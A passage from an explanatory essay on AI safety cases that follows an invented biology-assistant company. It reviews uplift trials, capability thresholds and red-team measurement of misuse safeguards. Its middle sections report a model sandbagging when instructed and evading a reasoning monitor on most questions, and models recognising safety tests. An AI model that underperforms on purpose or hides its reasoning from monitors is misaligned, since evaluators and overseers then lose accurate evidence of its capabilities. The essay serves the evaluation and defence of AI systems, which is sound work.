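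The word "argument" can cause confusion because Buhl and colleagues, who follow GSN, use it for the whole hierarchy of claims, while in CAE it means the reasoning at a single step. A reviewer who asks a developer for "the argument" could reasonably receive either. Neither notation prevents bad reasoning, since anyone can draw a line from a claim to a document that does little to support it.

### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

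Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments for an AI system's safety into four types. A developer can argue that the system lacks the capability to cause harm even without safeguards (inability), that measures around the system prevent harm (control), that the system could cause harm but reliably behaves as intended (trustworthiness), or that a credible AI adviser judges the system safe (deference).

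To make an inability argument, testers list ways to cause the harm with an unrestricted model. They then design proxy tasks, safe exercises that any model able to help with the harm could complete. They fine-tune the model on demonstrations of those tasks and show that it still fails. The developer must also argue that the model will remain incapable while it is deployed, and that the testers are about as inventive as real attackers. Attackers may later build better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, which a developer can demonstrate by showing that the model also fails easier versions of the tasks.

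A control argument follows the same pattern with the restrictions in place, and testers assume that some users, or the model itself, will try the best available way around them. A trustworthiness argument is harder to support because it depends on how the model behaves in situations nobody tested. Clymer and colleagues note that users may together put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did. Some inputs are also too rare to appear in testing. Deference also depends on a trustworthiness argument, because the developer must first show that the adviser is honest and competent.

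The choice among these arguments depends mainly on how capable the model is. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on inability first, then control, then trustworthiness, and finally deference as models improved. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but only for fairly weak models. A system that could do half of the mental work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous capabilities, so inability would no longer be a credible argument for its safety.

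Buhl and colleagues agreed, and warned that well-established methods existed only for inability arguments. AISI likewise wrote that it was not yet possible to build full safety cases for models significantly more advanced than those available then. Those judgements date from 2024, but they explain why a developer cannot simply switch to another argument when its model becomes more capable.

The biology company advertises its assistant's laboratory skill, so it can hardly make an inability argument for the system as a whole. The output filter and account monitoring belong to a control argument. Refusal training belongs to a trustworthiness argument, because it relies on the model's own tendency to behave well. Refusals are easy to count, but the company is using the count to support one of the more difficult types of argument. It could make an inability argument if it offered the public a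 version with much weaker biology skills, but students and technicians who wanted the help would get less of it.

### How the cyber template divides its claim

Goemans and colleagues use an inability argument because it is the simplest and best understood kind. Their top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. They divide this claim by type of risk, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and develop only the part on cyberattacks.

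The template then separates conventional cyberattacks from novel ones. These categories cover every attack by definition, because an attack either resembles known attacks or does not. However, most of the uncertainty falls into the novel category, for which nobody can write a full set of tests. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline.

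For conventional attacks, the developer lists scenarios and tests at least the easiest. In the worked example, a person with no technical expertise uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The sub-claim is that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next grade of attacker. The reasoning is that a system that cannot help with the least demanding attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This inference depends on the assumption that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models.

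Testers cannot let the model attack a real power station, so they use capture-the-flag exercises instead, in which the model tries to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the model can find weaknesses, and another tests whether it can exploit them. These exercises are easy to mark because the model either finds the string or doesn't.

A low score supports the sub-claim only if the exercises predict success in real attacks and the pass mark corresponds to a real level of skill. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well novices and apprentices perform using only internet search. Goemans and colleagues prefer to measure this experimentally, but they acknowledge that study volunteers may lack an attacker's motivation and face different practical limits.

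The developer must also choose how to run the test. A person can work with the model in a chat window, or the model can work as an agent, either alone or with hints from an evaluator. Both chat and agent tests matter, because an attacker could achieve more by building an agent than by chatting.

The last part of the template deals with elicitation, evaluators' efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities. A model may score badly because the evaluators used poor prompts or gave it too few tools. It may also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024. Since then, OpenAI's researchers have found a model that recognised standard safety tests almost every time. Recognising tests makes sandbagging much easier, though it doesn't show that a model is underperforming.

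The template includes defeaters, or reasons a claim might be false, at several points. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer's list of scenarios could miss them. Commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly. A hostile state may have better training data than the evaluators. Goemans and colleagues suggest responses to some of these defeaters, such as conservative pass marks, and leave others for a full safety case. They also treat each claim as either true or false, although they recognise that a developer will be more confident in some claims than in others.

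### Later work on the parts of a case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) classifies the claims, arguments and evidence that safety cases contain. It divides claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based, and arguments into demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based and normative. Evidence may come from experiments, the model's internal mechanisms, comparison with other systems, experts, formal proof, other models or use in the field. The categories can overlap, and a developer can combine them to build a case.

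Lee and colleagues' method is broader than the four types of safety argument in Clymer and colleagues, which all concern whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe. Lee and colleagues apply it to an ordinary government system that evaluates bids for contracts. Many such tasks have no answer key, so evaluators often argue that the AI does no worse than the people or software it replaces. This argument is weak if nobody ever certified those people or that software either.

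The biology claim is comparative too, because it concerns what the assistant adds to the tools attackers already have. If a more dangerous model appeared elsewhere, the biology assistant might add less to the risk without becoming safer. The company would have to say whether it compares the assistant with the tools available at release or those available later.

Lee and colleagues also explain that a safety case for AI needs more frequent revision than one for a railway signal because developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training. If a company builds its product on another firm's model, that firm may also update the model without notice. If the biology company rents its model, it may have to negotiate the right to keep the tested version before it can promise anything for twelve months.

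### A one-page case for the biology assistant

A first draft of the company's case might begin like this, with invented figures:

> We claim that, for twelve months from release, the assistant will add less than 1 in 100,000 to the probability that someone carries out a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The claim covers the September version, which is open to anyone with a free account and can search the web but cannot order materials or operate equipment. Its safeguards are refusal training, an output filter and staff who review suspicious accounts. An attacker can get help by making requests that the policy prohibits, by asking permitted questions, or by running the model without its safeguards. We allow these routes to add less than 3, 5 and 2 in a million respectively, which keeps the total below 1 in 100,000. We assume that attackers already have search engines, textbooks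 and the other AI models on sale at release, and that outside developers cannot fine-tune the assistant. The known defeaters are that the model may have recognised our test, and that attackers may ask questions unlike ours or spread their questions over several companies' assistants. The safety case expires twelve months after release, or earlier if we change the model, give it a new tool or learn of a jailbreak that works reliably.

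The table lists the sub-claims beneath that argument and the evidence the company has so far.

| Route | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited requests | 1. The model refuses nearly all direct, single-message requests | 990 refusals in 1,000 requests |
| Prohibited requests | 2. It also refuses people who reword their requests, persist or share prompts that worked | None |
| Prohibited requests | 3. The filter and account reviews stop most of the harmful answers the model still gives | None, as the company switched the filter off for the test |
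| Prohibited requests | 4. The answers that get past every safeguard help attackers too little to exceed the limit for this route | None, as biologists checked the grades but did not estimate how much the answers would help |
| Permitted questions | 5. Ordinary laboratory help, added up over many conversations, stays within the limit for this route | None |
| No safeguards | 6. Theft or misuse by staff is unlikely enough to stay within the limit for this route | None |
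| All | 7. The company has not underestimated how many people would attempt an attack, or their skill | None |
| All | 8. The three routes include every way of getting help from the assistant | True by definition |

The refusal result supports sub-claim 1 but provides no evidence for sub-claims 2 to 7. Even a perfect score would not support sub-claim 5, because it concerns permitted questions. Sub-claim 8 holds for the same reason as the division between conventional and novel cyberattacks, and has the same drawback. The company can be sure it has named every route and still not know what happens on the route that uses permitted questions.

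If biologists found that nothing the model could say in answer to a prohibited request would help an attacker, sub-claim 4 would be enough for that route and the refusal rate would hardly matter. The company's own advertising makes this inability argument doubtful. If that argument fails, the company needs strong evidence for sub-claims 2 and 3, which requires testing the safeguards under attack. Sub-claims 4 and 5 require measuring how much the assistant helps an attacker.

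The next table compares the draft with the company's original announcement.

| | List-based claim | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Answers that break the weapons policy | A biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people |
| Context | Whatever set-up the testers used | The September version, with free accounts, web search and three named safeguards |
| Threshold | None stated, though the company was satisfied with 99% refusals | Less than 1 in 100,000 added over twelve months |
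| Coverage argument | None, beyond the choice of categories | Three routes that include every way of getting help, each with its own limit |
| Adversary | Someone who asks openly, once | Novices and experts who reword requests, hide their purpose or steal the model |
| Assumptions | Unstated, including that a refusal prevents harm | Written down, so that a reviewer can dispute them |
| What would refute it | Many more failures in a repeat of the test | Good evidence that any route adds enough risk to push the total over the limit |
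| When it expires | Never | After twelve months, or after a listed change |

The safety case doesn't make the assistant safer, and in its present state it doesn't justify releasing the product. A reader might find the original announcement more reassuring because it doesn't show what evidence is missing. The company can gather that evidence or make a smaller claim. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers of more capable systems may have to narrow their safety cases, for example to specific applications instead of general release. If the biology company admitted only staff at supervised institutes, it would face far fewer unknown users under sub-claims 5 and 7, but it would need evidence that its identity checks work.

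### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety-critical systems at the University of York, question whether the use of safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power justifies using them for AI, as AI researchers claim. That history supports the choice only if AI researchers also adopt the techniques those industries use, and Feakins and colleagues find that AI researchers have not adopted many of them.

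Their main complaint is that Clymer and colleagues, like Goemans and colleagues, address safety too late by concentrating on the decision to deploy. A developer who follows this approach can train a model, look for dangerous behaviour at the end and present the failure to find any as a reason for release. Aircraft makers test engines against bird strikes, but their safety argument starts with the design. An AI developer's equivalent would explain why it chose the training data, adopted a new architecture (the basic structure of the model) and added each safeguard.

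The cybersecurity framework they criticise for omitting an argument is the template by Goemans and colleagues. Its diagram connects the claim about novel cyberattacks directly to the monitoring, the revision procedure and the emergency plan. The text beside it partly explains the connection, since a developer that cannot predict new attacks has to watch for them. But the claim is that the system poses no unacceptable risk from such attacks, and the evidence shows only that the developer would notice one and respond. The template also needs to argue that an attack would develop slowly enough for the response to limit the damage. Goemans and colleagues list the opposite possibility as a defeater but do not answer it. The gap would be worse in a biological case, because switching off the assistant would not contain a pathogen that had already been released.

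Feakins and colleagues also criticize two recommendations by Clymer and colleagues. The first is to turn safety cases into fixed standards where possible, which Feakins and colleagues think would defeat the purpose of a flexible method. The second is to have outside experts write a "risk case" against each system for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The ministry's decision does not settle whether risk cases would help with AI, where a developer knows far more about its system than a regulator does.

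Some AI researchers address safety before and after release, so the charge that the field considers only the moment of release is too strong. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a living document. They advise developers to sketch the argument during design and training, use it to find missing safeguards and keep the evidence as they go, so that safety becomes part of the design. After release, the developer should compare its estimates with what happens, for example by tracking how often refusals succeed in real use. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but consider it brief.

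Feakins and colleagues make a similar judgement about *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), which includes steps for development and the period before deployment. They object that it allows a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, even though decisions at one stage affect all the others. They also read it as treating an organisation's safety culture as relevant mainly to weaker systems, whereas they think culture matters more as capability grows. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much of the safety case should rest on a system's whole life, and less about whether to consider it.

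How much a safety case relies on final tests depends partly on how well design decisions predict behaviour. An engineer can often calculate how a thicker fan blade will respond to a bird strike, but an AI developer that removes papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data has to test what the model can still do. Final tests will therefore probably carry more weight for AI than for aircraft, though they can be stronger evidence when the developer also has a reason to expect the result.

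Feakins and colleagues sketch their own case in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to a catastrophic impact, and they examine two hazardous events, one involving weapons capabilities and the other a model that hides its real aims. For each, they look for controls during development, during deployment and afterwards. In their weapons example, the developer cannot remove all the relevant material from the training data, so it also trains the model with human feedback. Because that is imperfect, it adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before answering. Someone responsible for the risk must then decide whether to accept what remains, including the risk that training with human feedback may make the model more likely to flatter users. Like the template it criticises, the sketch is an illustration based on published research and not on a particular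 product.

The biology company could add this kind of evidence to its own case by recording why it trained the assistant on specialist laboratory material, what it left out, and why it offered free public accounts instead of checking who its users are. Those decisions directly affect how much help users can get through permitted questions. If the company starts writing the case only after training, retraining the model may cost too much, and restricting access may be the main change it can still make.

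## Measuring how much the capability adds to harm

The ten answers that got past the biology assistant's refusals matter only as much as they would help an attacker, so a developer has to know how much the model can help an attacker before anyone can judge whether it refuses often enough.

Specialists use the term "uplift" for how much a system raises a person's chance of causing a harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Measuring uplift shows how much risk the system would add if every safeguard failed. It also shows whether the developer can make an inability argument, which is that the system is safe even without safeguards because it can't help anyone cause the harm.

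A short formula connects uplift to the company's claim. Let N be the number of people who attempt an attack in a year, p the chance that each succeeds without the assistant, and R the factor by which the assistant multiplies that chance. When the probabilities are tiny:

added yearly risk ≈ N × p × (R − 1)

Suppose that ten people a year try and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. An assistant that doubles each person's chance adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, which is the company's entire limit. Tests of the assistant can help estimate only R. The company must get N and p from elsewhere, and an error in either changes the answer as much as an error in the tests.

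### Choosing what to test

Most of a model's abilities are irrelevant to an attack. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with the decision that the test will inform, then describing the attacker, and only then choosing abilities to measure. In their example, an official worries that software developers at a power plant or similar site might attack it from inside. The developers can already program and know the network, so a test of the model's general programming ability would be a poor measure of the danger. A better test is whether the model helps them move between computers undetected. Gekker and colleagues give priority to abilities that remove a bottleneck, solve the hardest part of the work or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale.

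OpenAI suspects that a main bottleneck for novices who want to make a known biological weapon is laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by doing. For experts who want to make a new one, it looks instead at creative ideas and pathogen design. A model could greatly help novices but barely help experts, so a single score for "biology" would be misleading.

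### From quiz questions to trials with people

The easiest evidence to gather comes from questions with known answers. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra four sets of questions about laboratory work and compared its results with thresholds based on expert performance. In the virology set, the model had to select every true statement and no false ones to get credit.

| Question set | Questions | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | Expert threshold |
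|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

High scores show that the model has knowledge many experts lack, but not that a novice would know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer or manage to carry out a right one.

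Agentic tasks, in which the model uses software tools to complete a long job, are closer to real work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, asked models to rebuild biological AI systems from the papers that described them. A version of Astra without biology refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is evidence that the model can finish a technical project by itself, at least when all the work is done on a computer.

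In expert red teaming, specialists question the model as an attacker might and judge whether its plans would work. They can spot a fatal mistake that a marking scheme would miss, but the verdict may depend on a handful of people. Experts also fill gaps from their own knowledge without noticing, so it is hard to separate the model's contribution from theirs. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports expert red teaming alongside knowledge questions, long virology tasks and uplift trials.

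A controlled trial measures uplift directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. The difference between the groups estimates what the model added. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They solved the problems on a computer, so the result doesn't show what they could have done in a laboratory.

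### Why a low score may mean little

All these methods depend on how well evaluators elicit what the model can do. As an invented example, suppose a harmless model has a 95% chance of a low score. If the evaluators use one plain prompt and no tools, a dangerous model might have a 70% chance of a low score too. A low score would then be only 1.4 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, so it would be weak evidence of harmlessness. If skilled evaluators spent weeks on prompts, tools and further training, the dangerous model's chance might fall to 10%, and a low score would be 9.5 times as likely from a harmless model. This difference explains why OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound.

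Refusals can lower a model's score, which is easy to overlook. Astra correctly answered 38 of the 60 questions about tacit knowledge, or 63.3%. OpenAI then counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as correct, which raised the total to 54, or 90%. SecureBio instead leaves out refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44 here, or 86%. Both corrected scores exceed the expert threshold of 80%, while the raw score is well below it. A developer that relied on the raw score could present well-trained refusals as a lack of knowledge, then count the same refusals again as a safeguard.

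Testers can keep refusals from lowering a model's score by using a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model scored 0.35, both below the threshold of 0.60. Because the helpful-only model did no better, refusals do not explain Astra's low score.

People can also be poor at eliciting a model's capabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. A trial with novices therefore measures what novices currently get out of a model, which may be much less than a practised user could get.

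OpenAI also tested whether Astra could sandbag. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught the deception on fewer than 11% of the affected questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. The experiment shows only that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but that still weakens any inability argument that relies on low scores alone.

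### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with physical laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. In the summer of 2025 they worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

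The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone had received four hours of training in how to use such models. Nobody taught the participants laboratory technique or told them which materials to choose from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

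The five tasks modelled reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core workflow: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus (here, a laboratory stand-in that makes cells glow green). Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This comparison was the study's main outcome, chosen in advance. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), and the ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

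Other results favored the language-model group. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The language-model group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the language-model group.

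Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the five tasks. They estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true factor is above 1. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one fixed in advance.

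### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

A trial can miss a real effect if too few people succeed in either group. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were much lower, and they calculated that the trial therefore had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The reviewer from earlier can use Bayes' theorem to interpret the trial's non-significant result. With the usual 5% standard, the trial would produce such a result about 95% of the time if the model gave no help, and 64% of the time if it doubled the odds. The ratio is 1.5, so if she began by thinking those two possibilities equally likely, she would end at 60% for no help. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, and so a 27% chance of missing it. If she began by thinking no help and a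 tripling equally likely, the same result would move her to 78% for no help.

A trial large enough to detect a doubling would be expensive. Write p₁ for a success rate of 6.6% and p₂ for 12.4%, which is what doubling the odds would give. A standard approximation for a 90% chance of detection is:

people per group ≈ (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 440

That is almost 900 people, nearly six times as many as took part. Easier tasks would reduce the number because more people would succeed, but the results would provide less evidence about the hard steps that matter most to an attacker.

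The intervals are also too wide for the biology company's purposes. If there are ten attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, multiplying that chance by 1.4 adds about 4 in a million to the yearly risk, and multiplying it by 2.62 adds about 16 in a million. The company's draft allows less than 5 in a million for ordinary laboratory help, so the trial's results are consistent with an added risk within that limit or about three times that limit. This calculation also assumes that a factor measured on one laboratory task applies to a whole attack, which nobody has shown.

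### What the trial says about newer models

The study provides very little direct evidence about models released since, because participants mostly had models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models are improving and users are learning to get more from them.

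The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, but better models or specialised tools could reduce those errors. Teaching beginners to handle cells without contaminating them looks harder. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, possibly because beginners learn hand movements more easily by watching. A more knowledgeable chatbot might not change that, but one that could watch the user through a camera and correct mistakes might.

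The trial was also easier than an attack in some ways, because participants had an equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. A developer can't cite either the few participants who finished or the lack of statistical significance as evidence of whether novices could build a weapon.

Zhang and colleagues' factor of 4.16 is for accuracy on a computer problem, whereas the factor of 1.4 is for success at a laboratory task. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can greatly improve a novice's answers while adding much less to the novice's success in the laboratory. A developer should be wary of inferring either high or low laboratory uplift from question scores.

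### How inability arguments expire

Developers use the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks to turn this evidence into decisions. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be reasonably easy to measure, closely connected to a real threat, and clear enough for experts to agree on whether a model has crossed it. They recommend settling disagreements before the test, because an argument over what counts as crossing the threshold is much more damaging once the score is known.

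Anthropic has narrowed its argument that its models are unable to help people make biological weapons. In 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 provided the uplift described in its third safety level, so it released the model with that level's safeguards. By September 2026 its policy had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says a model with CB-1 capabilities "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and requires the model to replace rare expert talent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic therefore no longer argues that its model cannot help a novice with known weapons, and makes the inability argument only for novel ones.

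Its reasons for the second judgement are largely comparative. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi described similar reasoning about an earlier model and found it sensible. I agree, provided that the judgement about the comparison model was right. If it was wrong, the error carries over to every model compared with it. A series of modest improvements can also add up to enough to cross a threshold.

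The threshold can also change. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 once referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet, since a model could help an expert team considerably without being able to replace its best member. "Not CB-2" findings for two models are therefore comparable only if both used the same definition.

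The change was faster in cybersecurity. OpenAI had begun to plan as though each new model could reach its High level, which covers models that can break into well-defended systems through unknown flaws or help substantially with stealthy intrusions. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for the unreleased model Astra. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

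A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that its training data had inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate work led by experts, Astra built a chain of attacks that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

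An inability argument that was reasonable for a model released in January would thus have been untenable for one released in September. A developer that relies on an inability argument would be wise to prepare the argument that will replace it.

### Deciding before the evidence is clear

OpenAI was less certain about how to classify Astra's biology skills than its cyber skills. After adjusting for refusals, OpenAI found that Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four question sets in the table. It believes that two of those may be saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the test to distinguish between them. It concluded that Astra should "precautionarily" count as High, but said that further laboratory studies of uplift might change this.

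The reasoning behind such a designation is a comparison of two mistakes. Suppose that restricting a harmless model costs C, that releasing a dangerous one as if it were harmless costs H, and that q is the probability that the model is dangerous. Restriction is the better choice when q × H exceeds (1 − q) × C, or:

q > C / (C + H)

If leaving a dangerous model unrestricted is 99 times as bad as restricting a safe one, a developer should restrict the model whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. The developer doesn't need to prove that the model is dangerous, and an ambiguous test result is a reason for caution.

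Treating a model as High as a precaution has drawbacks. Students and researchers may face restrictions because of an ability that the model doesn't have. The label also becomes less informative, because two models labeled High may differ greatly in what they can do. A developer might stop looking for better tests once it has applied the label, although it will still need them to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough or the next threshold is close.

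OpenAI did not apply the same caution to the Critical level in biology. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests for that level, which involve predicting the results of laboratory experiments, and OpenAI concluded that High safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI acknowledges that thresholds for several of these tests are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tests also measure stand-ins for weapons design, so the results support only a provisional inability argument.

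### Added risk compared with what?

Gekker and colleagues describe two ways to set a capability threshold. A developer can set it at the level where the risk becomes unacceptable, which leads to a claim about absolute risk. The developer can also set it at the level that exceeds what attackers can already get, which leads to a claim about marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds.

The argument for using marginal risk is that developers should be responsible only for the risk their release adds. If attackers can already use an equally capable model, withholding the biology assistant would deprive students of help and prevent no attacks. But every developer can make the same argument. Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds 9 in a million to the yearly risk, compared with the models already on sale. Each increase is below a limit of 10 in a million, but together they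 add 90 in a million. Because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, a rule based only on marginal risk sets no limit on the total.

Measuring absolute risk avoids this, but a single developer may be unable to control the total risk. If a rival's model has already pushed it over the limit, no decision by the biology company will bring it back down. A regulator can limit the total across companies. A company can at least report its assistant's effect against two baselines, one with the models now available and one with no language models at all. Readers can then see both the accumulated risk and the assistant's share of it.

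The choice of baseline determines what a trial's control group should be able to use. Hong and colleagues blocked language models for their internet group, so they measured what such models add to internet access. The biology company assumes in its draft that attackers already have the other AI models on sale at release. To test that claim, its control group would need those models too, and the difference between the groups would probably be smaller and harder to detect. The baseline must also match what attackers can use. Only vetted users have direct access to Mythos 5.1, so a public model that equals it could still greatly increase what everyone else can do.

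Until a trial or expert testing shows otherwise, the biology company should assume that its assistant can help an attacker.

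## Measuring whether the safeguards hold

Once the biology company assumes that its assistant can help an attacker, it has to show that its safeguards stop enough attackers from getting that help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also bases the safety case on safeguards once a model has dangerous capabilities.

A refusal rate on fixed prompts cannot show that the safeguards hold, because attackers change their prompts when the model refuses them. The company needs to know how long a capable and persistent person would take to get past the refusal training, the output filter and the account reviews together. It also needs to know how much that person would gain, and whether the remaining risk is below its limit.

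*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could find out whether its safeguards hold, using the example of an imaginary developer whose assistant would be dangerous without them. AISI explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that the aim is to set thresholds on measurements of the safeguards, so that a test result leads to a decision about release.

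The example concerns novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The developer trains the model to refuse, checks users' identities, filters requests and answers, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its defences every 24 hours.

### How much effort an attacker needs

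Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of an attack, and they keep it from the people who build the safeguards. A red team then tries to get the model to answer the requests. Its members can word the requests however they like, take them in any order and use anything a novice could obtain, including published jailbreaks. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the same model gives without safeguards).

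Each tester's results can be plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against hours of effort. The curve can show a difference between two assistants that score the same on a fixed test. Both might refuse 99% of the same 1,000 prompts, even though a skilled tester gets past one assistant's safeguards in an afternoon and needs two months to get past the other's.

A long delay is good evidence only if the testers were skilled and wanted to succeed. The imaginary developer hires contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them a bonus for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them owns shares in the company, since a shareholder could profit from a release. The testers' level of access also matters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers could find more sophisticated weaknesses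 when the company gave them prototype safeguards and unprotected versions of its models.

Some safeguards, such as account bans, are awkward to test alongside the others. Testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks, so the developer leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

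With daily updates alone, a tester who finds a jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests before the next update. The experts in the example judge that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day, so the developer also updates the safeguards after every three successes during the test. If the experts are wrong and an attacker can save up 60 answers for later, the test will overstate how much the updates slow the attacker down.

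### From effort to risk

Clymer and colleagues convert the red team's results into risk with what they call an uplift model:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attempts. The developer calculates the risk with no assistant and with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk the release adds.

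Safeguards lower the risk in this model by making attackers spend more time:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

A novice would make Q requests a day to an unprotected model, so r requests take r/Q days. The red team's curves give E(r), the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for those r requests. An attacker who spends r/Q plus E(r) has the same chance of success as someone who made r requests to the unprotected model.

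Suppose an attacker needs answers to 60 requests and makes three a day. Without safeguards, he would need 20 days. If the red team's results show that getting past the safeguards for all 60 would add 40 days, he would need 60 days. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, the safeguards reduce the number who get all 60 answers by 80%, even though a sufficiently patient attacker can still succeed.

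The model has six assumptions. The table adds a way in which each could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | A better model shortens the work |
| The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | A widely reported attack prompts imitators |
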